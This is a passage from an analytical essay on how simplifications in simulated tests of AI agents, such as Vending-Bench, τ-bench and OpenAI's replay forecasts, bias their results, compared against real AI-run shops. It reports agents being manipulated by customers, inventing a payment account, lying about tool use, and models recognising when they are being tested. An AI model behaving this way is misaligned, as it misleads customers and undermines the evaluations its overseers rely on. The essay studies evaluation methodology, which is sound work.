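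Letting Vending-Bench's customers talk would probably involve all four. The formula produces only daily totals, so the designers would have to replace it with individual purchases and redesign the test around them, adding tools for offering discounts and refunds. They would have to represent demand as particular people with tastes and budgets, and decide what sort of office those people work in. If they used language models as the customers, they would also introduce a new idealisation, because simulated customers tend to be more cooperative than people.

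Chua and Luo (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, reply that requiring idealisations to be fully reversed is too strict. They point out that physicists do scrutinise their idealisations, and they distinguish procedures that work within a model, between models and through measurement. For a simulated vending machine, the designers could change one setting, compare the simulation with one built differently, or open a real shop.

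### The table

Before choosing among these, the designer can list what she has simplified. For each idealisation, she writes down which premise it makes false, which conclusion it could affect, whether it makes the result too high or too low, what evidence she has for that direction, and whether she can remove it. For example, τ-bench allows only one exchange per order, which makes the environment premise false for a shop that allows several. This rule makes the agent's success rate too low, and the evidence is the failed Rossi run. To remove it, she would have to rewrite the policy, the tools and the correct outcomes of the affected tasks.

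The table below does the same for Vending-Bench. The main conclusion is that an agent which makes money in the simulation would make money from a small shop in an office. The table uses only evidence available to a reader of the paper in February 2025, before the results from real shops.

| Idealisation | Premise it falsifies | Conclusion it touches | Expected error | Evidence for the direction | Removable? |
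|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers never speak | User | Profit; which model is better | Profit too high | Developers train assistants to be helpful, so they may grant bad requests | Yes, by rebuilding the customers |
| GPT-4o guesses how sales respond to prices | User | Profit | Unknown | None | Yes, with real sales records |
| Every real supplier the agent writes to replies | Environment | Profit | Too high | Real firms ignore some e-mails | Yes, by making some suppliers unhelpful |
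| Filling the machine is free | Environment | Profit | Slightly too high | People charge for such work | Yes, by adding a wage |
| Nobody corrects the agent | Environment | Profit; "the agent can give up" | Profit too low | Runs failed that the agent could have saved by waiting a few hours | Partly, by adding a helper |
| Unsold stock counts at its purchase price | Scoring | Profit; which model is better | Too high | In its best run, Sonnet kept buying goods while it had plenty in storage | Yes, by counting only cash |

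Four of these errors make the profit too high, one makes it too low, and the direction of the sixth is unknown. These counts don't determine the direction of the total error, because one large error can outweigh four small ones. The designer can use the list to see why the profit may be wrong and to decide what to investigate first, starting with large errors that would change her decision.

She should also treat her predictions about the direction of each idealisation's effect as guesses. For example, when Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, the agent sold no more than before, though one might expect it to do better without the fee. It seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day, perhaps because it no longer faced a regular cost.

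The rows of the table may not be independent. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* (Rice, 2019) criticises accounts of modelling that separate a model into accurate and inaccurate parts and then defend the inaccurate ones as distorting only what is irrelevant. Listing each idealisation in its own row makes it easy to think this way. In a real shop, customers who can talk to the agent may exploit it, but they may also point out its mistakes, so letting the simulated customers talk would also change the row about correction.

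### A month in a real shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment, and customers could message the agent on Slack, a workplace chat program. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, reports that the shop lost money over about a month.

The loss by itself is weak evidence against the simulation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to increase its net worth in two of its five simulated runs, so one unprofitable month with a related model is unsurprising. The reasons for the loss are better evidence, because they differ from those behind the failed simulated runs. Customers talked the agent into giving them discount codes, and it let others use those discounts to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave away goods, including a tungsten cube.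 An employee's joking request for such a cube had started a fashion for metal objects, which the agent offered for less than it had paid because it hadn't checked the cost.

The row about silent customers therefore gave the right direction for the effect, and that idealisation seems to have mattered most. The assumption of free labour mattered much less, if at all. The agent had to pay Andon Labs by the hour for physical work, but Anthropic doesn't mention this among the causes of the loss.

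The shop didn't test the row about suppliers, because the agent's e-mail tool couldn't send real messages and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent. The agent did find sellers of unusual products online and reorder goods that were running low, so some of the skills tested in Vending-Bench carried over to the shop.

The prediction about correction was only partly right. One employee questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic staff when staff made up 99% of the customers. The agent agreed and announced that it would stop using discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

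The shop's value fell most sharply when the agent bought many metal cubes that it would sell for less than they cost. Vending-Bench's score would not have shown this loss until the agent sold the cubes, because it would have valued them at their purchase price until then.

Some failures don't appear in the table. The agent told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. A designer could have anticipated this kind of problem, because money in the simulation always reaches the machine and the agent never has to tell customers where to send it. It would have been much harder to predict that the agent would offer to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Someone who noted in advance that the simulated customers don't speak could reasonably have predicted requests for discounts, but not the demand for tungsten.

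The real shop also differed from an ordinary one because Anthropic's employees immediately tried to make the agent misbehave, which customers elsewhere may not do. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* describes several such attempts on most days at each of the company's machines, which were in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The company values these attempts as a safety test but acknowledges that they may make the setting less realistic. The losses show that customers can exploit an agent in ways that Vending-Bench leaves out, but not how much money an agent would lose somewhere more ordinary, such as a dentist's waiting room.

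### Later shops and newer models

Later trials used newer models, which makes them harder to compare with the first. The Andon Labs report covers seven machines and more than 500 users. Anthropic's second report titled *Project Vend* (2025) covers the months up to December. *Vending-Bench* (2026), a second-hand summary, gives simulation results from a revised benchmark, Vending-Bench 2.

| Trial | Model | Result | What else was different |
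|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench, February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Net worth rose from $500 to $2,218 on average | – |
| Project Vend, spring 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Lost money | Real customers, who could talk to the agent |
| Seven office machines, to August 2025 | Six models | No meaningful profit | Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in |
| Project Vend, to December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Few loss-making weeks | New tools and procedures, several sites |
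| Vending-Bench 2, November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $3,839 after a simulated year | Harder suppliers, a longer run |

Better models may not have solved the problem on their own, because Anthropic had also given the agent a record of its customers, a web browser and a display of what each item had cost. The agent had to check prices and delivery times before it answered a request, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. A second AI agent, acting as chief executive, cut the number of discounts by about 80%, but it also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. The staff were also growing tired of haggling. To find out how much the model itself contributed, the researchers would have had to run the old model with the new tools, or the new model with the old ones, with similar customers.

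Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the only model in the table with its own results from both a simulation and a real business. It finished the simulated year with money left, and the real shops mostly stopped having loss-making weeks in the period when Anthropic introduced it. This supports the simulation only mildly, because the two set-ups had different customers and tools.

The agents' weakness towards persuasive customers shrank but didn't disappear. In August, Andon Labs described an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 that agreed to sell $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. By December, the agents in Anthropic's shops handled honest requests well, but they were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system. According to Retail Customer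 Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026), they quickly manipulated it. The row about silent customers therefore still belongs in the table, though the size of the error depends on the model, its tools and the people it serves.

The revised benchmark removes some of the original idealisations. The additions listed in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* include dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The design draws on experience with the real machines. The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year, so an agent can no longer raise it by stockpiling goods.

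In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human employees greet customers and fill the shelves. The headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes one of the agent's mistakes. The original benchmark's score would have hidden this mistake by valuing each unsold candle at its purchase price.

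It is unclear whether the shop makes money. Pena (2026), in *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, quotes a claim that it was making a profit. Retail Owners Institute's *When an AI agent opens a new store*, which draws on other news reports, puts the shop's revenue to date at only $2,000. It also quotes Backlund saying that Luna can do each task on its own but may lack something more strategic.

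If he is right, the table omits one of Vending-Bench's idealisations. The designers chose the business and its location, so the agent only had to run it, whereas Luna had to decide what kind of shop to open on a street where nobody had asked for one. A new row would list this choice under the sampling premise, with inflated profit as the expected effect and one shop as the evidence so far. Petersson (2026), in a talk also called *Vending-Bench*, describes turning the operating histories of real shops and cafés into repeatable tests. These histories could also help other designers find idealisations they had missed.

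## Varying the idealisations to see whether the conclusion holds

A table of idealisations contains guesses about how each simplification affects the result. The designer can check some of these guesses inside the simulation by changing a simplification and rerunning the test. In a sensitivity analysis, she changes one assumption and measures how much the result changes. In a robustness analysis, she builds the simulation in several ways and checks whether every version leads to the same conclusion.

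Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how varying an assumption can reveal whether a conclusion depends on it. Schelling's simulated residents live on a chessboard and move house if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. They quickly segregate when they strongly prefer their own group, but they also segregate when the preference is only mild. Segregation in the model therefore doesn't depend on strong prejudice, so the objection that real people aren't that prejudiced doesn't undermine the conclusion.

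### What to vary, and how far

The designer should first vary the assumptions that are doubtful and could change her decision. In Vending-Bench, for example, nobody knew whether GPT-4o's guesses about prices made the profit too high or too low, so varying them would be more informative than adding a small wage for filling the machine.

She then needs a range of values that covers what real customers plausibly do. For the share of very short messages, she could try the 1% found for GPT-4o on τ-bench, the 29% found for people, and a higher value, because customers typing on a phone may be terser than paid participants.

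*AgentWorld* (2026) generates simulated users from personality scores between 0 and 1. It draws each score from a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation the designer chooses, then changes scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1. A mean of 0.2 for agreeableness gives a mostly disagreeable population. If the standard deviation is also 0.2, about 16% of users score exactly 0, a cluster of extremely disagreeable users that the designer may not have intended. Such a population is useful for finding failures, but for a forecast the mean and standard deviation have to come from real customers.

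The last choice is whether to change assumptions one at a time or together. With six assumptions and two settings for each, changing one at a time takes seven versions of the test, including the original. Testing every single change and every pair of changes takes 22 versions, and testing every combination takes 64. One pass through τ-bench's retail tasks costs about $70, so the three options cost about $490, $1,540 and $4,480. Whichever option the tester chooses, she should use the same tasks in every version, so that a change in the tasks' difficulty isn't mistaken for an effect of the assumption.

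### An invented example with a threshold

In this invented example, a retailer is choosing between two agents. With simulated customers who volunteer everything, agent A succeeds 85% of the time and agent B 78%. The retailer suspects that her real customers are less forthcoming, so she makes the simulated customers give details only when asked. A's success rate falls to 45% and B's to 62%.

Some real customers probably withhold information and others don't. If a share w of them withhold it, A succeeds in 85 − 40w per cent of chats and B in 78 − 16w per cent. The two success rates are equal when w is about 29 per cent.

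| Customers who withhold information | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| 20% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 29% | 73.4% | 73.4% |
| 50% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 62.0% |

The retailer first asked whether the simulated customers were realistic, which is hard to answer. She can now ask whether fewer than 29% of her customers withhold information, and find out by reading old chats. Suppose 20% of the customers in a random sample of 200 chats withhold information. The margin of error is between 5 and 6 points, so the true share is probably below 29% and she should choose A.

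If the sample gives 27%, the true share could be anywhere from about 21% to 33%, so she can't tell which agent is better. But A leads by only 2 points at 21%, and B leads by less than 1 point at 33%, so she can pick whichever is cheaper.

The threshold is only as accurate as the four success rates used to calculate it. If B's true success rate with forthcoming customers is 80% instead of 78%, the threshold drops to 23%. Measuring that one rate to within 2 points would take about 1,600 independent runs. The formula also assumes that customers who withhold information bring requests of the same difficulty as everyone else's, and that they respond to the agents as the simulated ones do. The second assumption is the user premise again, limited to the habit of withholding information.

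### Difficult simulated customers

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, ran such a sensitivity analysis with four types of difficult customer. The first asks for services the agent can't provide. The second makes small talk and complains if the agent ignores it. The third gets angry when the agent is slow or reports a failure, and the fourth sends very short or unfinished messages.

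An agent might do worse with such a customer only because the customer never said what he wanted. To prevent this, a program splits the customer's instructions into pieces of information and tracks which ones he has mentioned. If he tries to leave before mentioning them all, the program makes him supply the rest. The team also discarded and reran any conversation in which something was still missing.

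They ran five agents four times on each of 157 τ-bench tasks. The success rates were:

| Agent's model | Cooperative | Unavailable services | Small talk | Impatient | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5% | 41.7% | 39.5% | 45.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.4% | 36.8% | 32.3% | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.9% | 26.6% | 20.4% | 24.8% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.8% | 18.5% | 14.7% | 17.8% | 16.4% |
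| GPT-4.1-nano | 12.0% | 10.0% | 6.8% | 8.8% | 8.0% |

On this benchmark, small talk hurt every agent's performance the most. The tests also included 89 tasks from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about booking trains, taxis, hotels and restaurants. Across both benchmarks, small talk reduced success rates by a relative average of 29.1%. Agents often failed to take a necessary action while dealing with it.

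These changes clearly affect a forecast of an agent's success rate, but they affect the comparison between agents much less. The five agents stayed in the same order with every type of customer in the table, and their order on MultiWOZ didn't change with the type of customer either. But the order differs between the two benchmarks, which have different tasks and tools. With cooperative customers, Llama leads Qwen3-30B by 14 points on MultiWOZ and trails it by 6 on τ-bench. A designer who has varied only the customers should therefore say so if she calls her ranking robust.

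Impatience did less harm than small talk on average. Part of the harm came from apologies, which all the agents made far more often to angry customers. The apologies used up some of the 30 steps allowed in each run and could make the customer angrier still. Shim and colleagues judged that 30 steps were enough to finish a task, but the measured effect of impatience may still depend partly on this limit, which is a separate idealisation.

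The size of an effect also depends on how the designer produces it. When the team, for comparison, used only a prompt to make simulated customers both impatient and incomplete, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on MultiWOZ fell only from 93.5% to 92.4%. With the team's own simulated customers, which use separate programs to add the behaviour, it fell from 92.7% to 80.1%. A designer who had tried only the prompt would have concluded that the agent copes well with such people. Nine annotators preferred the team's customers in about 70% of comparisons, which is some evidence that they are more realistic, but nobody checked which version predicts an agent's success with real people.

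These agents are small or fairly old models, and stronger ones may perform better. But *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark covering ten domains, also reports that agents perform substantially worse with emotionally variable users and persistently breach policy.

Idealisations are more worrying when developers train an agent on simulated conversations, because the agent can come to depend on an idealisation, and a test that uses the same one won't reveal it. When Shim and colleagues trained a small model only on conversations with cooperative customers, it succeeded 91.6% of the time with such customers and 61.2% with those who asked for unavailable services. Adding difficult customers to the training data raised the second figure to 85.7% without lowering the first.

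### When changes affect each other

Measuring each change separately and adding up the effects can underestimate their combined effect. For GPT-4.1-mini on MultiWOZ, small talk alone lowered performance by 3.4 points and incomplete messages alone by 4.5, but customers who did both lowered it by 16.6, more than twice the sum of 7.9. Small talk combined with unavailable services lowered it by 6.7 points, almost exactly the sum of the separate effects.

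The effects of changes can also overlap. *ECom-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for customer support in online shops, tested all eight combinations of calm or angry, patient or impatient, and clear or vague customers. GPT-4o, as the agent, succeeded 58.3% of the time with calm, patient and clear customers. Anger alone lowered this rate by 3.3 percentage points, impatience alone by 10.2 and vagueness alone by 13.3. All three together lowered it by 18.3 points, less than the 26.8-point sum of the separate drops.

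The experiment used only 20 tasks, which the researchers picked because the customer's personality made a large difference to the results. If they ran each task three times, each rate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the pattern may be partly chance. The general lesson doesn't depend on this pattern. A designer who wants to know how an agent will do with her customers should finish by running one version with every setting at its most realistic value.

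Even that version shows only how simulated customers react to the change. In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) varied users' personalities and the AI's attributes in 2,000 simulated conversations, then ran a parallel experiment with 290 people. The conversations included job negotiations with an AI hiring agent and transactions in which the AI might hide information. The simulations reproduced personality types fairly well, but people seemed more sensitive than the simulated users to the AI's visible attributes. If the retailer tests two tones of voice for her agent and the simulated customers respond equally well to both, they may just be less sensitive to tone than her real customers.

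### What agreement between simulations proves

Climate scientists generally agree that nobody should base a projection on a single model (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2020, *Multi model ensembles in climate science*). The same advice seems sensible for simulated tests. The retailer could use several language models as the customer, or compare a working copy of her tools with a language model's imitation of them. Philosophers of science have long disputed whether agreement between such versions is evidence about the real world.

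In 1966, the biologist Richard Levins recommended studying the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways, because every model of a population contains false simplifications. He thought that if the models agreed despite their different simplifications, the result probably came from what they had in common. He applied this method to the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broad range of conditions.

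The philosopher William Wimsatt extended this in 1981 to results that scientists reach by several independent means, including measurements. He also warned that the means may only appear to be independent. A series of models had seemed to show independently that natural selection between groups is weak, but they shared assumptions that were unfavourable to group selection.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to Levins in 1993. If we know that one of a set of models is true, whatever they all imply must also be true. But we rarely know this, and if all the models are false, it is unclear why their agreement should be evidence for the conclusion. They may agree only because they share a false assumption.

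Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova added a more practical objection in 2011. Modellers usually vary a few assumptions and keep many others fixed, so agreement among their results doesn't justify the fixed ones. On this view, robustness analysis helps scientists find hypotheses worth testing but doesn't confirm them.

How much several favourable tests should raise confidence depends on whether the tests are independent, as an invented example shows. Suppose the retailer thinks her agent's real success rate is equally likely to be above or below 70%. A simulated test has a 90% chance of giving a result above 70% if the real rate is above 70%, and a 30% chance if it is below. One favourable test raises her confidence that the real rate is above 70% from 50% to 75%. Three independent ones raise it to 96%. If the three tests share their faults so completely that they always give the same answer,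 her confidence stays at 75%.

Real tests fall somewhere between these extremes, and it is hard to say where. The retailer can more easily apply Jonah Schupbach's 2018 account, which holds that a further method adds support when it could rule out a rival explanation of the earlier results. In the 1820s, Robert Brown saw grains from pollen jiggling in water, and one possible explanation was that they were alive. Looking at more pollen could not have ruled this out, because living grains would jiggle too. When Brown saw the same motion in powdered glass and rock, he could reject that explanation.

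In the τ-bench study with people, an agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose language models than with human customers. Someone who had only the simulated results could have overestimated the agent's performance because the models agreed. An obvious alternative explanation for their agreement is that these models, as trained assistants, all simulate customers who are easy to serve. Testing with another model of the same type would not rule this out. Zhou and colleagues say that agreement among simulated users can make us more confident that a result isn't peculiar to one model or prompt, but that claims about real users still need to be checked with people.

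A simulated customer built from handwritten rules could test the rival explanation that the agent succeeded because the language models volunteered information, since the designer can make it give each detail only when asked. If the agent still did well, that explanation would be wrong. The four models that researchers had trained to imitate people would not be suitable for this test, because they have trouble following instructions, which would introduce a different fault.

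Agreement between variations is stronger evidence when the result is about the simulated users themselves. Zhou and colleagues repeated their evaluation with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent instead of GPT-5.2, and the ranking of simulated customers by how closely they resembled people largely stayed the same. This counts against the explanation that the ranking was due to some quirk of GPT-5.2.

Seshadri and colleagues tried four language models as τ-bench's customer, and success rates varied by 9 points. This disagreement is informative too, even if the models are not independent of one another, because at most one of the different success rates can be exactly right.

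### Whether an error has one source

If a simulated test disagrees with reality, its designer will want to know which part of the simulation to repair. Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) argue in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* that finding that part may be extremely difficult or even impossible in a very complex model.

A climate model consists of smaller models of the air, ocean, clouds and so on. These affect each other throughout a run, so scientists can't work out what each one contributes by studying it alone. Lenhard and Winsberg call this "fuzzy modularity". Programmers also add kludges, improvised fixes that make the current version of the whole model work better. These fixes are hard to remove because later parts depend on them. Lenhard and Winsberg conclude that scientists can't tell how far each part is responsible for the model's successes and failures.

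O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, replies that scientists do trace errors to their causes, as Lenhard and Winsberg admit in some cases. At the National Center for Atmospheric Research in the United States, a model produced surface temperatures that were too high after scientists gave it new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and identified the parts of the model that simulate clouds as the main cause. A sceptic could still ask whether these parts caused 50% or 100% of the error, but O'Loughlin notes that one could raise this doubt about any diagnosis.

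The results for customers who make small talk and send incomplete messages show why both sides are partly right. Adding small talk lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 3.4 points when messages were complete and by 12.1 when they were incomplete, so there is no single answer to how much of the 16.6-point total loss is due to small talk. But the designer still learns that fixing either problem would recover most of the loss, which is what she needs to know to choose what to work on.

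Varying one assumption at a time measures the effect of each change only with the others held fixed, so a result of zero doesn't show that an assumption is harmless in general. In ECom-Bench, the agent succeeded with vague customers 45.0% of the time whether they were calm or impatient, but impatience did make a difference with clear customers. A designer whose standard customer is vague might see no effect and stop testing impatience. If she then improved the agent's handling of vague requests, impatience could start to matter.

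A simulated test has far fewer parts than a climate model, and the designer can replace some of them, for instance by hiring people to play the customers. She has less control over a simulated customer's individual habits. Zhou and colleagues found that a prompt telling a language model to be less polite can also make it more uncertain, so she may be unable to change one habit at a time.

Prompts also collect makeshift fixes. A designer may add "give your order number when asked" to the simulated customer's prompt because an early version of her agent got stuck without it. In *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, Lenhard argues that such fixes, along with tuning, wear away the separation between a simulation model's parts. If she has tuned the prompt for GPT-4o and then puts another model in the customer's role, a change in the success rate may come from the new model or from a prompt that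 doesn't suit it. She can reduce this problem by recording why she added each line and rerunning the test without any line whose reason no longer applies.

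## Checking a simulation by its forecasts

Several simulations can agree because they are all wrong in the same way. A designer gets stronger evidence by using a simulation to predict something about real use and then measuring it. For example, the retailer could write down before launch that her agent will give about 75% of customers what they are entitled to, then have staff judge a random sample of the first month's chats.

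Before anyone reads the chats, she should decide how staff will judge them and how large a forecast error she will tolerate. Otherwise she may choose whichever standard makes the forecast look good. She also needs another forecast for comparison. If her previous agent satisfied 74% of customers and the new one satisfies 75%, a forecast of no change would have been almost as accurate without a simulation.

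### Replaying conversations before a release

OpenAI has made forecasts like this for its GPT-5 series, using the replay method. Williams and colleagues have the new model answer a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old one. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about what a tool returned. The share of answers with each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast. After the release, the same grader grades real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the actual rates with the forecasts.

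The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It left out business accounts, chats with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The team froze only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcome, and reconstructed those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact.

The replay's forecasts were compared with those of two other methods. The first was to use a set of difficult prompts from OpenAI's existing safety tests, made up of real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. These prompts cover nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The second was to assume that each kind would stay as common as it had been with the previous model.

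### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The replay was good at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among the nine kinds of misbehaviour that both methods cover, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 20 kinds, the replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

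The gap between the methods is partly due to extremism, which accounted for three of the difficult prompts' six misses. The prompts had produced no failures in that category with any model, so they predicted neither a rise nor a fall. Without extremism, the replay was right in nine of the ten remaining cases and the prompts in seven. When the real rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, the replay did no better than the prompts. It predicted the right direction in eight of 14 cases, and the prompts did so in nine.

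Before a release, a developer has only the replay's predictions of which rates will change a lot. In the published figures for the same nine kinds, the replay predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases. The direction was right in ten of them, and the real change was that large in seven. A large predicted change is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the prediction often overstates the real change.

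The forecasts of the rates themselves were less impressive. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
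| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do sums but acts as if it had searched for something. This behaviour became three times as common, although the forecast implied that it would almost disappear. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

OpenAI puts the median error of all its forecasts at a factor of 1.5, equivalent to predicting 15 cases, or about seven, when there are really ten. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Both figures are less impressive than they sound, because some misbehaviours are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for assuming no change, with a median error of about 1.5 for both. The largest error from assuming no change was only about fivefold.

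The formal comparison also gave no support to the claim that the replay was more accurate than the no-change assumption (p = 0.66). It scored each forecast by the probability assigned to the number of cases that later occurred. The replay scored better for 11 of the 20 kinds of behaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. This scoring rule gives more weight to errors about common behaviours. The replay's bad forecast for fabricated facts worsened its average slightly more than its excellent forecast for lying about tools improved it.

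Williams and colleagues point out that the replay came closer to the actual rate than the no-change assumption did for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only three of the other nine. But dividing the cases this way favours the replay. A forecast of no change must be badly wrong when a rate has changed a lot, and is hard to beat when the rate has hardly changed.

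### When the team froze the forecasts

The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, before the release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts in April, when people were already using the model but nobody on the team had seen the results. After seeing them, it found and corrected two mistakes. A small p-value in this table is evidence that the replay beat the rival:

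| Version of the forecasts | Against no change | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March, before the release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| April, before the team saw the results | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| April, with the mistakes corrected | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

One of the mistakes was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was. The other weakened the forecasts from the difficult prompts. Williams and colleagues say that the last comparison with the difficult prompts does not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

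The forecasts the team made before the release therefore didn't clearly beat either rival. With only nine or 20 categories to compare, these tests could easily miss a modest advantage. The difficult prompts were also a rather weak rival for predicting rates, because they produce test scores, which the team had to convert into real rates by fitting a line through results from just three earlier models.

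The history shows why registering a forecast is worthwhile. Readers can see that the April changes improved the result and that the corrections removed most of that improvement. If the team had published only the April version, readers would have seen a p-value of 0.006.

### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from real use, or because people's conversations have changed since the old model answered them. Williams and colleagues separate these causes with a replay that is possible only after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answers messages from its own real conversations. This gives three comparisons. The numbers in the last column are invented, and suppose that the real rate of some misbehaviour is 20 per 100,000:

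| Comparison | What differs | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations, against GPT-5.4 in real use | The surroundings | 10 against 20, or 0.5 times |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, against GPT-5.4 replayed on its own | The conversations | 18 against 10, or 1.8 times |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, against GPT-5.4 in real use | Both | 18 against 20, or 0.9 times |

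The first two ratios multiply to give the third, since 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. The forecast is only 10% too low because the replay halves the rate and the old conversations nearly double it, so the two errors almost cancel. A developer who looked only at the forecast would not see either error. If the next model's users wrote much the same messages as before, the second ratio would fall from 1.8 towards 1 and the forecast would be about 50% too low.

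The first comparison tests the environment premise, because the model and the kind of conversation stay the same while the tools and software around them differ. It can't separate that premise from two others, because the same ratio would also change if a fault in the replay program broke the execution premise, or if the model recognised the replay and behaved differently. The second comparison tests the sampling premise, that old conversations represent the ones the new model will have. The third tests all of these premises together.

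For GPT-5.4, the surroundings caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With perfect surroundings, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main fault was that the replay generated answers with different software from ChatGPT's, and says it has since fixed this. If so, the next forecasts should be much better, but the study includes no ChatGPT forecast made with the repaired software.

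Using only the newest conversations may reduce the problem of old ones. The team found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week for the same model than from one model to the next. Part of this variation arose because OpenAI sometimes changes a model's standing instructions after release. A forecast made before such a change predicts the behaviour of a slightly different system.

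None of the three comparisons tests the scoring premise, because the same grader assesses both the replayed and the real answers. If it misses half of all lies in both, the forecast may match the measured rate perfectly while the true rate is twice as high. People would have to grade a sample of the answers themselves to detect this error. The team used graders that OpenAI had already validated for its published safety reports, but acknowledges that some kinds of deception are visible only in a model's reasoning, which later models might write out less openly.

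The premise about simulated users hardly applies here, because the replay stops after one answer. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. Forecasting whether a retailer's customers end up with the right keyboard would still require simulating whole conversations.

### Simulating the tools

Replaying coding agents' work is harder because a single session can involve hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and websites that have since changed. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model write the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent.

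On its own, this model has to guess what a file contains. The team therefore gave it the record of the original session, so that it could repeat a response when the new agent gave the same command. They also gave it a copy of the code from that time, in which it could run commands safely, and a searchable collection of earlier commands and responses. It could read network services but not change anything on them.

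To measure realism, the team showed another model the beginning of a session with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had them all, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid helped on its own, and the benefits seemed to add up.

The team had revised the simulator's instructions over eight rounds to fool this judge, while also trying to improve the judge. A different judge might still notice something this one missed. The record of the original session also becomes less useful as the new agent's actions diverge from the old one's, which is when a designer most needs to know what would happen.

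Replaying sessions with the model that had originally handled them provides more direct evidence. With simulated tools, GPT-5.4 misbehaved at close to the same rates as in the real sessions, or in OpenAI's words "just about, within error bars". This supports the environment premise for GPT-5.4. The team also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more in most categories, but published no rates from GPT-5.5's later use to compare with the forecast.

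### Whether the model notices the replay

Since a replay consists almost entirely of real conversation, it gives the model few signs of a test. Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2:

| Sign of awareness | Real use | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 calls the conversation a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The reasoning says that this is a test of alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
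| The reasoning considers how someone will check or grade the answer | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

In most of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests, people were trying out what it could do or asking for help with schoolwork. Conventional tests were easy to recognise from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

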